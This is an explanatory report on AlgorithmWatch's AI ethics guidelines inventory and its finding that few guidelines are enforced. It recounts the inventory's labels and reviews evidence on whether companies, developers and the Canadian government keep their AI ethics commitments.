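# AlgorithmWatch's AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory and its finding that few guidelines are enforced

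## What was the AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory?

AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* is a free online database of documents about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich, opened it in April 2019 and closed it to new submissions in April 2024. It remains online as an archive. When AlgorithmWatch released a rebuilt version in April 2020, it reported that only ten of the more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms.

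An AI ethics guideline is a published document, other than a law, that describes how AI should be developed or used. Most are soft law, meaning rules and principles that create no legal obligation. A guideline can still have an enforcement mechanism, which is a procedure that attaches a consequence to breaking it. For example, a professional body may expel a member, or a certifier may revoke a certificate. A guideline can also have an oversight mechanism, which is a person or body that checks whether anyone follows it, with or without the power to punish.

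Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Zweig founded AlgorithmWatch. According to its *Mission Statement*, the organisation focuses on socially relevant software that predicts or prescribes human action or makes decisions automatically. It prefers the term automated decision-making (ADM), which covers systems that use algorithms to make or prepare decisions about people. The inventory is therefore broader than its name suggests, and includes guidelines for big data and health data as well as those with AI in the title.

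### The wave of guidelines, and the one from Brussels

Most of the documents date from 2017 to 2019. Of the 157 entries in the archive, 135 carry a year, and 116 of those fall in that period. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Google, SAP and Deutsche Telekom issued their own principles in 2018. Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai made ethical principles part of their AI strategies. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a set that 42 countries adopted.

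In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write one such text, a set of ethics guidelines for the whole EU. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains that the many existing principles left organisations unsure which ones to respect. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), derive seven requirements from them, and add a list of questions developers can use to check their own systems.

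In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among the group's 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, industry held 26 seats, half the group. Four members were experts in ethics. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, told the journalists that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were at first responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and came back with research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and it was.

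Part of this happened before the public saw anything. The law firm Freshfields noted in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that an earlier, leaked draft had a section of red lines listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the December 2018 draft, the group wrote of "critical concerns" instead and admitted that it had not agreed on how concerning the listed areas were, if at all. On 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) stated on a slide at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

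Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, had ensured the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but told Wired that the group's work had been balanced and had not favoured industry.

Smuha gives a more favourable account. The group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its view by a vote. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did, including Metzinger. She also says that members often did not divide by sector on the most disputed points. Her examples are the risks of general AI and a proposed principle of beneficence, not the red lines. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if a section on long-term risks stayed in, which supports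 her point.

Smuha wrote as the group's former coordinator and Metzinger as a member who had lost an argument, but their accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. The final text states that certain fundamental rights are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. It also still discusses covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, so most of Metzinger's subjects remain. The flat statement that these particular things are off limits was removed, and that was the part an outsider could have checked. In an opinion piece that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts as *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise of which he was not proud, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

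Companies faced no legal consequence for ignoring the guidelines. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidance, and its expert groups have no power to make law in any case. Smuha considers it misplaced to blame the group for this, and points out that the same 52 people published policy recommendations in June 2019 asking the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". The guidelines themselves stayed voluntary. In July 2020, the group presented a practical version of them, a checklist for self-assessment, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page.

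Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing", which means using the language of ethics to look responsible or to ward off regulation without changing conduct. The term was in print by 2018, when Wagner used it in the subtitle of *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger emphasizes delay. The longer a company can keep an ethical debate going, the longer it takes for a law to disrupt its business, and he thought that governments sometimes played along. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes firms that publish guidelines to wash away concerns about their policies. Both accounts are partly about motive, which a document rarely reveals, while it is much easier to check whether a document sets out any consequences for breaking it.

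### From launch to archive

AlgorithmWatch published an English translation of Klöver and Fanta's article and linked it to the new inventory. In the launch text, AlgorithmWatch cited the EU guidelines and a British House of Lords report as part of a "flurry" of frameworks, and asked readers to send in any it had missed.

It also gave some first observations. All the documents included similar principles on transparency, non-discrimination, accountability and safety, and some added human rights or a demand that AI benefit society. Only a few companies had written their own guidelines. More often, a coalition or university had written them and invited others to sign. The documents usually stated intentions, along the lines of "we will ensure our data sets are not biased", but few explained how to carry them out. Only three or four indicated any oversight or enforcement mechanism.

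AlgorithmWatch doubted that anyone would ever manage a comprehensive analysis of the guidelines, since one document alone, from the engineers' association IEEE, ran to 290 pages. It wrote loosely of "a lot of virtue signalling", though its argument was more moderate. It said that a public promise has some value, because employees, campaigners and academics can hold the organisation to it. But an organisation that makes a promise without setting up a mechanism to enforce it gives others reason to suspect "mere window-dressing", and the burden of proof falls on it.

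The list grew quickly, and later in 2019 AlgorithmWatch reported 83 entries and credited its readers' contributions. The researcher Veronika Thiel began a separate, systematic search in May, and by October she had 109 documents from 95 issuers. Thiel's *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much Ado About Little") lists 25 issuers from civil society, 24 private companies or company partnerships, 18 governments and 9 universities. The rest were industry associations, professional bodies and a few others. The documents went by many names, including commitments, principles, guidelines, recommendations, declarations, white papers, a directive, a "consideration" and three oaths.

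The revised inventory, which Thiel had expected in February 2020, came out that April with a search function, filters and new categories. Each entry now shows the issuer's country and sector, usually the year, and one of three labels for how binding the document is. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) announced the new version and the figure of ten. By then the private sector, governments and civil society were about evenly represented, whereas company documents had been scarce at the launch.

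In a background essay for the site, the same two writers argued that most of these texts are close to business ethics, which weighs commercial interests against right conduct, and have little to do with the philosophical study of machine morality. They wrote that the texts are meant to influence politics and the economy. AlgorithmWatch intended the database to help researchers study them as political and economic tools.

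The inventory was only partly crowdsourced, although writers often describe it simply as crowdsourced. Readers did send in documents, and AlgorithmWatch thanks 28 contributors by name, including its co-founder Zweig, "and many more." But Thiel had also searched for documents herself. She, Haas and Gießler evaluated the submissions, and Haas and Gießler classified them. When AlgorithmWatch closed the submission form, it wrote, "Efforts to crowdsource it have failed." The organisation had built the inventory from its own resources, without dedicated funding, and could no longer maintain it. It does not explain why crowdsourcing failed. Probably people were willing to send links, but a small staff still had to do the checking, sorting and updating.

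The home page gives April 2020 as the date of the last update, so the form apparently stayed open for four years before the closure while the public list went unchanged. The list therefore shows the field as of spring 2020. Its exact size is unclear, since AlgorithmWatch gives 167 guidelines on the home page and 173 on the page about the project.

### What the list contains, and where it comes from

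Company principles make up a good part of the inventory. It includes documents from Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Sony, Telefónica and Vodafone, some of which have several entries. It also includes reports and strategies from governments and parliaments, such as the House of Lords' 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* and a French national strategy. Among the oaths is a Hippocratic Oath for data scientists from the French group DataforGood. The German trade union federation DGB and the service workers' union ver.di each have a paper on AI and work, and the international federation UNI Global Union has a list of ten principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life's Rome Call is also included.

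Some entries are guidelines only in a loose sense. *AI Now Report 2018*, from an American research institute, is a research report with recommendations. *AI Governance: A research agenda*, from the University of Oxford, is a research agenda. One of Google's entries is an advisory council, not a document. AlgorithmWatch left out adopted legislation on the ground that it is binding by definition.

Of the 157 entries, 72 come from a European country or the European Union and 42 from the United States, together nearly three quarters of the list. Another 23 are marked "International". One entry, a South African series of topical guides, comes from Africa, and none come from Latin America. Haas and Gießler acknowledged that most of the guidelines came from wealthy OECD countries and that the global South was poorly represented.

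Some of this imbalance arose because the large technology firms and the best-funded policy institutes were mostly American or European. Some of it came from who was searching. AlgorithmWatch warned at the launch that it must have missed documents because it lacked the language skills or because their issuers had not announced them widely. The entries support this. Germany has 17, several listed only under German titles, while all of Asia has 11. China has two, one of them from an institute of the United Nations University. German organisations are unlikely to have written half as many guidelines again as all of Asia, and a team in Berlin probably found the German ones first. The list alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

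## How did AlgorithmWatch reach ten out of more than 160, and does the count hold up?

Haas and Gießler gave each document in AlgorithmWatch's inventory one of three labels, based on what its issuer could do about a breach. The ten documents with "practical enforcement mechanisms" should be the ones labelled binding, but the published list has only eight of those. Enforcement is rare by either count, and how rare it looks depends much more on what counts as enforcement and which documents are included in the total.

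### The three labels

AlgorithmWatch defines a binding agreement as a policy whose issuer has the means or processes to sanction non-compliance. It mentions guidelines from government institutions and professional associations, certificates that an issuer can revoke, and companies with a structure for enforcing their own rules. Companies only need an ethics board or ombudsperson that people can contact about a violation and that has "at least powers to question the company's decision". It need not be able to reverse the decision or punish anyone, which makes this closer to oversight than to enforcement.

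A voluntary commitment is a clear guideline that an organisation or person agrees to follow, with no stated consequence for breaking it. OpenAI's Charter and the French oath for data scientists both have this label. A recommendation is a guideline for others, or one that asks for measures the issuer cannot carry out itself. The Toronto Declaration, by Amnesty International and Access Now, is an example. AlgorithmWatch points out that the labels don't indicate the quality of the ethics, so a recommendation may be better thought out than a binding agreement.

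Another reason AlgorithmWatch left laws off the list was that it saw little use in comparing a company's guidelines with the result of a legislative process. It was more interested in the documents that accompany and influence legislation. That is reasonable, but it keeps the count low by design. If a parliament turns a set of principles into a statute, the inventory still lists only the unenforceable principles. The result therefore describes soft law and doesn't show much about how much of AI is subject to binding rules.

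AlgorithmWatch is also inconsistent about what counts as binding. It says that it sorted documents by whether the issuer has "the means and processes" to ensure compliance, but its definition of a binding agreement requires only "means [or processes]". The difference matters for membership bodies, because almost any association can expel a member and so has the means, even if it has no procedure for complaints about AI.

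### Thiel's count of October 2019

Before the labels existed, Thiel made an interim count of the 109 documents she had by October 2019. From the start, she had looked for initiatives that explain how the issuer ensures compliance, who oversees it and what happens after a breach.

Thiel first judged that 54 of the 95 issuers might be able to set binding rules. That is the sum of her 24 companies, 18 governments, 7 industry associations and 5 professional bodies, so she seems to have gone by type of issuer. Companies can bind themselves, associations can bind their members, and a government can refuse to buy software from firms that ignore its rules. The international conference of data protection commissioners, by contrast, has no way to make a company follow its declaration, though Thiel considered the declaration important.

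Not every document from these 54 issuers was binding, however. Thiel found only one government entry that was more than a proposal, a commitment by Canada's finance ministry to use ethical software. She therefore looked at what kind of document each entry was. She assumed that a self-commitment or an oath should come with some mechanism, whereas "principles" and "guidelines" are closer to statements of intent. She did this partly to be fair to companies. Google's research division, for instance, had published material describing ethical principles without asking anyone to follow them, and it would be odd to fault that material for lacking sanctions.

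This left 32 entries, from 30 issuers, that should have had a mechanism. Three clearly did. Another four mentioned some oversight structure but left its authority unclear, and Thiel found nothing in the remaining 25. The three clear cases are 9% of the 32 entries and just under 3% of all 109. Including the four partial cases brings the total to seven, or 22% of the 32 and 6% of all 109.

I put more weight on the 6% than on the 22%, because an organization can easily avoid a test based on a document's label by choosing a different label.

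A company that calls its promise "principles" is not counted among the 32. Thiel also could not tell whether 12 entries, mostly from companies and industry associations, were binding. Even if all 12 had a working enforcement mechanism, the total would be at most 19 of 109, or 17%.

### Recounting the list

The April 2020 figure of ten out of more than 160 is about 6%, the same share as Thiel's seven out of 109. Haas and Gießler named none of the ten in the text of their announcement, so the only way to check them is to go through the list.

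The totals of 167 and 173 on AlgorithmWatch's website don't match, and one saved version of the list has only 157 entries. A numbered copy that Queen Mary University of London used for a student project around 2024 explains most of the discrepancy. It has 167 entries (the numbers run to 168, but there is no 38). None of the ten entries missing from the shorter version is a binding agreement. Seven are recommendations and three are voluntary commitments, and they include two Chinese documents and a declaration from the group IA Latam, listed under "International". Netidee's *Ethical Frameworks* (2022), a blog post from a project on AI and women's human rights, has the same tally as the numbered copy: 115 recommendations, 44 voluntary commitments and 8 binding agreements.

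Four of the eight come from the private sector: a French entry called ADEL, the principles of a group called reputable AI, Telefónica's principles, and an advisory council at Google. Three come from governments: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an advisory statement on research ethics from Canada's National Research Council, and the White House's guidance on regulating AI applications. The last is a statement by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American computing society.

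Anyone can reproduce a count of eight, but it is unclear what happened to the other two. The difference between 173 and 167 suggests that six entries dropped out, and two of them may have been binding. Haas and Gießler may instead have changed two labels, or counted mechanisms in a way that doesn't match the labels.

Seven entries shouldn't be in the total. Three are repeats, since an Internet Society policy paper is listed twice, and the French report *For a meaningful Artificial Intelligence* and a paper on gender inclusion each appear under two different issuers. The other four are labeled as recommendations but aren't guidelines: a New York Times article, "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I.", which is listed under the private sector; a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on the ethics of AI; the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*; and the Oxford research agenda.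 Removing all seven leaves 8 out of 160, or 5%, compared with 4.8% before. The errors would matter more to someone using the list to find out which principles are most common.

### What to divide by

The choice of denominator makes a much bigger difference. In the full list of 167, the labels fall like this:

| Issuer | Binding agreement | Voluntary commitment | Recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
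| Private sector | 4 | 22 | 15 | 41 |
| Government | 3 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| All others | 1 | 19 | 64 | 84 |
| Total | 8 | 44 | 115 | 167 |

More than two thirds of the entries are recommendations. A consumer group that publishes demands for the technology industry has no power to punish companies that ignore them, so the lack of a sanction isn't evidence that the group is insincere. Without the recommendations, 52 documents remain, of which eight (15%) are binding.

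The 5% figure is the share of all the guidelines that have any force. For the charge of ethics washing, 15% is more relevant, because it concerns organisations that have made a promise about their own conduct. But the 52 guidelines used to calculate it exclude those from issuers that could have bound themselves and chose to recommend something instead. Google could have made its *Responsible AI Practice* binding on its own staff, and governments could have bound their own departments far more often than they did. Haas and Gießler noticed that state actors mainly make recommendations for administrative bodies, and that many guidelines contain wording that plays down their scope, presenting them as a proposal or an aid to orientation. A fair share, using AlgorithmWatch's own labels, is therefore between 5% and 15%.

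### Two doubtful labels

In October 2019, Thiel counted the ACM's 2017 *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* among 12 unclear cases. She thought it suggested that the ACM sets binding standards for its members, but she found no public evidence of an enforcement mechanism and could not tell whether the ACM gave the statement the same standing as its industry standards. Six months later, the inventory listed it as binding.

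AlgorithmWatch may have learned something in between, since the entry has two additional links. Or Haas and Gießler may have thought it enough that an association can discipline its members. If so, they applied the rule unevenly, because the German Society of Informatics is also a membership body, and its ethical guidelines are listed as a voluntary commitment. None of the eight entries from professional associations is labelled binding (the ACM is listed as an industry association), although AlgorithmWatch names professional associations in its definition.

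The engineers' association IEEE is one of them. Thiel had expected its ethics initiative to bind members, because IEEE is known for setting standards, but all three of its entries ended up as recommendations. Haas and Gießler complained that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement IEEE's guidelines even though many of their engineers belonged to it. Any professional body's power is limited in this way, because it can expel an engineer but the engineer's employer decides what to build.

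Google's entry is harder to defend. On 26 March 2019, Google's president of global affairs announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had also sat on the EU's expert group. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to discuss difficult cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition.

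Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on gay and transgender people (Bergen, 2019, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, Bloomberg). Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Walker's post now opens with a note that the council "can't function as we wanted".

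AlgorithmWatch opened its inventory that same month. When it relaunched the list a year later, it still classed the council as a binding agreement. Even a working ATEAC would have been a doubtful case. Google (2019) described the council's task as considering "complex challenges" and offering a range of perspectives. It mentioned no power to impose sanctions and no way for outsiders to bring a complaint, which AlgorithmWatch's definition requires of an ethics board. The principles the council was meant to advise on are listed separately as a voluntary commitment. Without ATEAC, seven binding agreements remain, three of them from the private sector.

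### Errors in both directions

The count is too high because it includes ATEAC and perhaps because it includes the ACM. The White House document may not belong either, since its title describes guidance for regulation, which is different from a sanction against a developer. Canada's directive fits better because it is a government's instruction to its own departments, though they may not have followed it.

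Other errors make the count too low. The German AI association's quality seal is listed as a voluntary commitment, although AlgorithmWatch treats revocable certificates as binding. If the association can withdraw the seal, the label is wrong. A more serious problem is that companies may have procedures that outsiders cannot see. Walker referred to an "internal governance structure and processes" for putting Google's principles into practice. Such a process might block a product or dismiss an employee, or it might change nothing. Readers of the published principles can't tell, and AlgorithmWatch labels a document voluntary in either case if it states no consequences.

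This could change the result considerably. If all 22 voluntary commitments from the private sector had a real internal procedure behind them, the number of documents with a mechanism would rise from 8 to 30, which is 18% of the full list but 58% of the 52 documents that aren't recommendations. This is unlikely, but the inventory doesn't rule it out. The count is good evidence that few guidelines have a mechanism the public can see, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside companies. AlgorithmWatch cared more about what the public can see, because it held that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the promise.

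Haas and Gießler acknowledged that the variety of documents made them hard to classify. They did not report whether an independent second reader would have chosen the same labels. With so few binding agreements, a handful of different judgements could double or halve the number, but it would still be small next to 167.

### Other reviews

*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a review of documents from several countries and regions, reported a similar finding before AlgorithmWatch announced its ten. Almost none of the documents it reviewed were legally binding. That test is narrower than AlgorithmWatch's, because the inventory would also count a code as a binding agreement if it let a professional body expel its members, even though the code has no legal force.

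*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest numerical comparison, with a review of 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers first divided up the reading, then one team member went through all 200 documents so that the same person applied the categories throughout. The team settled doubtful cases together and classed 56% of the documents as recommendations, 24% as self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20% as government regulation, a category that includes non-binding government guidelines.

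They assessed legal strength separately. Of the 200 documents, 196 (98%) proposed soft law and nine (4.5%) proposed legally binding rules such as requirements or prohibitions. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a document could propose both, and at least five did.

The 4.5% is close to AlgorithmWatch's 5%, but the two figures measure different things. Corrêa and colleagues counted documents that propose legal obligations, whereas AlgorithmWatch counted issuers that can sanction a breach and left out adopted laws. The review's sample also drew on AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which, with 167 documents, was the larger of the two public collections the researchers started from. They removed duplicates and searched the web for more, but many of their 200 documents must be ones that Haas and Gießler had already labelled, so the review has the same gaps as the inventory.

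The share of documents proposing binding rules also depends on which documents are counted. Only governments can make law, and they had issued 24% of the documents. When Corrêa and colleagues looked at those alone, the share rose from 4.5% to 18.7%, so more than four fifths of the government documents still proposed no legal obligation.

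## Do organisations keep ethics commitments that nobody enforces?

Some organisations keep ethics commitments that nobody enforces, at least in part, but many have published nothing to show that they do. A few large companies have put real work into their AI principles, while others seem to have done nothing beyond announcing them. AlgorithmWatch's count can't settle the question, because Haas and Gießler read documents and did not observe conduct, and an organisation may keep or break a commitment whether or not anyone enforces it. Other researchers have come closer to studying conduct, but most relied on what companies chose to publish about themselves.

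### What AlgorithmWatch knew about conduct

Haas and Gießler complained that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement IEEE's guidelines. They probably based this on *Ethical guidelines issued by engineers’ organization fail to gain traction*, an article by Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism.

In June 2019, AlgorithmWatch wrote to Facebook, Google and Twitter to ask how they planned to implement *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's treatise on automated systems. The letters gave examples of products that seemed to fall short. One of IEEE's principles is that people should be able to discover the basis of an automated decision, but Facebook told users only that "many factors" determined which posts they saw. Another is that every decision should have an "unambiguous rationale", but Google explained that an advert "may be based on general factors". Twitter replied that it agreed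 with the principles, Google sent a vague comment, and Facebook promised an answer but never sent one.

This is weak evidence for an unqualified claim about three companies. The examples show that some Facebook and Google products did not meet two of the principles in 2019, and an unanswered letter shows little about what engineers do. Kayser-Bril was more careful, and wrote that Facebook and Google showed no sign of implementing the guidelines. He also does not indicate that any of the three companies had promised to follow them, and AlgorithmWatch itself lists *Ethically Aligned Design* as a recommendation. Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's managing director, told Kayser-Bril that he was asking the "wrong question", since the principles were meant to educate the profession and shape policy. Karachalios considered them a success on that measure because the OECD had based its own principles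 closely on them. The episode shows that companies can disregard another organisation's guidelines, which is different from breaking their own.

Thiel's example is better here because Apple had made a promise. It belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies, whose members promise to work "to protect the privacy and security of individuals". Apple employees nevertheless listened to and evaluated recordings of users speaking to Siri, its voice assistant. According to Thiel, this was deliberate quality control. Apple had mentioned it somewhere in the terms of use but had not asked for explicit consent, and it stopped only when it was threatened with a class action.

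Apple could argue that it had kept even this promise, because a company can be "working" to protect privacy while its staff listen to recordings. Thiel treated scandals like this as the best evidence that companies seldom apply ethical principles in their design work. But scandals are a poor way to estimate how often companies break their promises, because journalists report the failures and not the products that companies quietly changed to keep a promise.

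### Whether a code changes what developers choose

Many guidelines address individual engineers, and their effect is easier to test. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The experiment used the ACM's general code of ethics, which is a different document from the statement on algorithms that AlgorithmWatch lists as binding.

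Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers based most of the scenarios on questions that developers had posted online, and the rest on an earlier study of business students. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat a pollution test.

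The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. This was still true when the researchers counted only the students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

The experiment had about 50 professionals in each group, though, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option (35 of 49), compared with 50% of those who had not seen it (28 of 56). A gap that large would matter if it were real, but it may well be chance, since the researchers made 22 such comparisons and the students showed no similar gap.

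The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compares a specific code with a general appeal. Participants only said what they would do, and they may be less scrupulous at work than they claim. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Their own null result adds to this mixed evidence. The experiment can't show whether enforcement would have helped, because nobody in either group faced a penalty.

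None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had said they would build the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to do so. The researchers suggest that developers may respond more to a real case with known consequences than to a code of ethics. But they did not assign students to hear about the scandal, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

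### What companies did with their principles

An engineer's choices matter less if the employer has already decided what to build. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) searched for published evidence of what 24 companies that build their own AI had done. Nineteen had issued principles, and the other five had committed themselves only by joining the Partnership on AI. De Laat used AlgorithmWatch's inventory as one of several lists for finding companies, and AlgorithmWatch thanks him as a contributor. The two samples therefore overlap, but he did his own research into what the companies had done.

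Seven of the 24, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing on the subject. Altogether, 14 had announced no concrete change in how they governed AI, and two had only made their teams more diverse. The remaining eight had set up an ethics committee or review board, but only three of them (SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind) also had a standing group of outside advisers.

Half of the companies had produced no training material or software to help staff apply the principles. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more than the rest. IBM, for example, released free software with about ten techniques for reducing bias in the training data, the model or its predictions. Google's What-If tool lets a developer change one detail of a person's record and see whether the model's prediction changes. Staff at the three companies also proposed standard forms for documenting datasets, models and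 AI services. De Laat concluded that these three were not merely ethics washing, and that it was too early to judge the companies that had published nothing.

The first part of that conclusion is reasonable if ethics washing means doing nothing of value, because the tools exist and anyone can download them. It is unclear whether the three companies' products became fairer. De Laat could not tell whether an ethics board had ever stopped or changed a project, because the companies publish their procedures but not the results. He also cites research showing that developers mostly use explanation tools to check their own models, so the people affected by a decision still don't receive an explanation.

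De Laat's findings fit poorly with AlgorithmWatch's labels. Telefónica's principles are among the few company documents that the inventory lists as binding, but he found an ethics course and a self-assessment there, and no ethics committee. Of the eight companies that did have a committee, the inventory lists the principles of five (Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and DeepMind) as voluntary commitments. The comparison is loose because he finished his work about a year after the inventory's last update, but it suggests that a company's published principles are a poor guide to what it has set up internally.

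SAP, for example, now puts every AI project through a mandatory ethics assessment, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). It has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, prohibits certain "red line" uses and declines projects that fail its standards. The number of projects it declined would be more informative than the number it reviewed, but this process is much closer to enforcement than the inventory's label for SAP implies.

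Outside pressure seems to have changed some decisions where principles had not. In 2018, Google cancelled its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon after employees protested. In mid-2020, Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition software to police departments, and IBM left the business. De Laat attributes this mainly to years of pressure from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, with support from AI researchers. Apple backed down over Siri in a similar way.

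### Promises made to a government

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. They were more specific than most AI principles, and the companies made them publicly to a government, but the White House did not set up any way to monitor compliance.

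For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Otherwise it received zero, even if it had acted but published nothing about it.

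The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score is not a fair comparison with the others.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Undisclosed compliance is especially plausible here, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment suited them poorly. But weight security accounts for only three of the 30 indicators, and even if every company had earned all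 three points, the overall average would have risen only from 54% to about 62%.

The scores can also be too generous. Some indicators are very broad, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children, and one well-documented programme might be enough to earn the point. It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The researchers' automated search went back to the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, and a company that already tested its models could score well by carrying on as before. The 54% is best read as the share of the promises for which the public can find evidence of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to provide such evidence.

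### More principles, little proof

The companies that signed the White House commitments were mostly leading AI developers. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares companies' social performance, looks at a wider group of 200 large technology companies, including chipmakers, telecoms operators and online platforms. In early 2023, 44 of them had public AI principles. The number rose to 52 that September and to 71 a year later. The latest count, in the alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, is 77, or 38%.

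Far fewer companies go beyond principles. Only 24 of the 200 companies explained how they govern AI internally, and 41 mentioned respect for human rights in their principles. None gave proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, which is a study of how a company's AI systems could affect people's rights and what the company should do about the risks. The World Benchmarking Alliance states in its summary that no company discloses the results of such assessments, but in its detailed findings it says that companies claiming to carry them out "rarely" disclose the results. One assessment that Microsoft commissioned, on technology licensed to law enforcement agencies, came close to meeting the criteria.

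None of the 200 companies published an assessment, but most had never promised to. The 41 that mention human rights are a better group for judging whether companies broke promises, though even they could say that respecting human rights doesn't oblige them to publish a particular kind of report. The result is better evidence that outsiders can't check these companies than that the companies broke their word.

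The World Benchmarking Alliance also runs a campaign in which investors press technology companies to be more open about AI. During the first phase, from 2022 to 2024, 19 of the 44 companies on its list published their first AI principles. Some told the Alliance privately that the investors' interest had prompted or speeded up the decision. That is evidence of some influence, though the Alliance is judging its own campaign and many companies were adopting principles at the time anyway. The investors now ask how companies put their principles into practice, but the Alliance reports that those details "remain elusive". Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively taking part in the talks by late 2025. Investors have apparently found it easier to get companies to publish principles than to show how they apply them.

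### A binding rule in Canada

By contrast, AlgorithmWatch lists Canada's rules for its own departments as a binding agreement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

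The answers place the system on one of four levels, and the duties increase with the level. Departments must test every system for unintended bias and tell people how to challenge a decision. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. A level three system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level four system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

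The consequences are less definite than the duties. If a department doesn't comply, the Treasury Board may take any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate. A separate framework lists consequences for institutions and individual officials. These provisions meet AlgorithmWatch's definition of a binding agreement, but no penalty is automatic, and the government that runs the systems also decides whether to impose one.

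Compliance was slow at first. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an article in The Research Money, cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Board replied that more would follow, and more did. Quality was also a problem. Departments had often left the early assessments to their IT staff. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* cites Benoit Deshaies, who worked on the government's third review of the directive, for the view that technical staff may lack the background to judge social and legal effects. Nearly half of the published assessments concern systems at the immigration department. That department may automate more than others, or other departments may be publishing less than they should.

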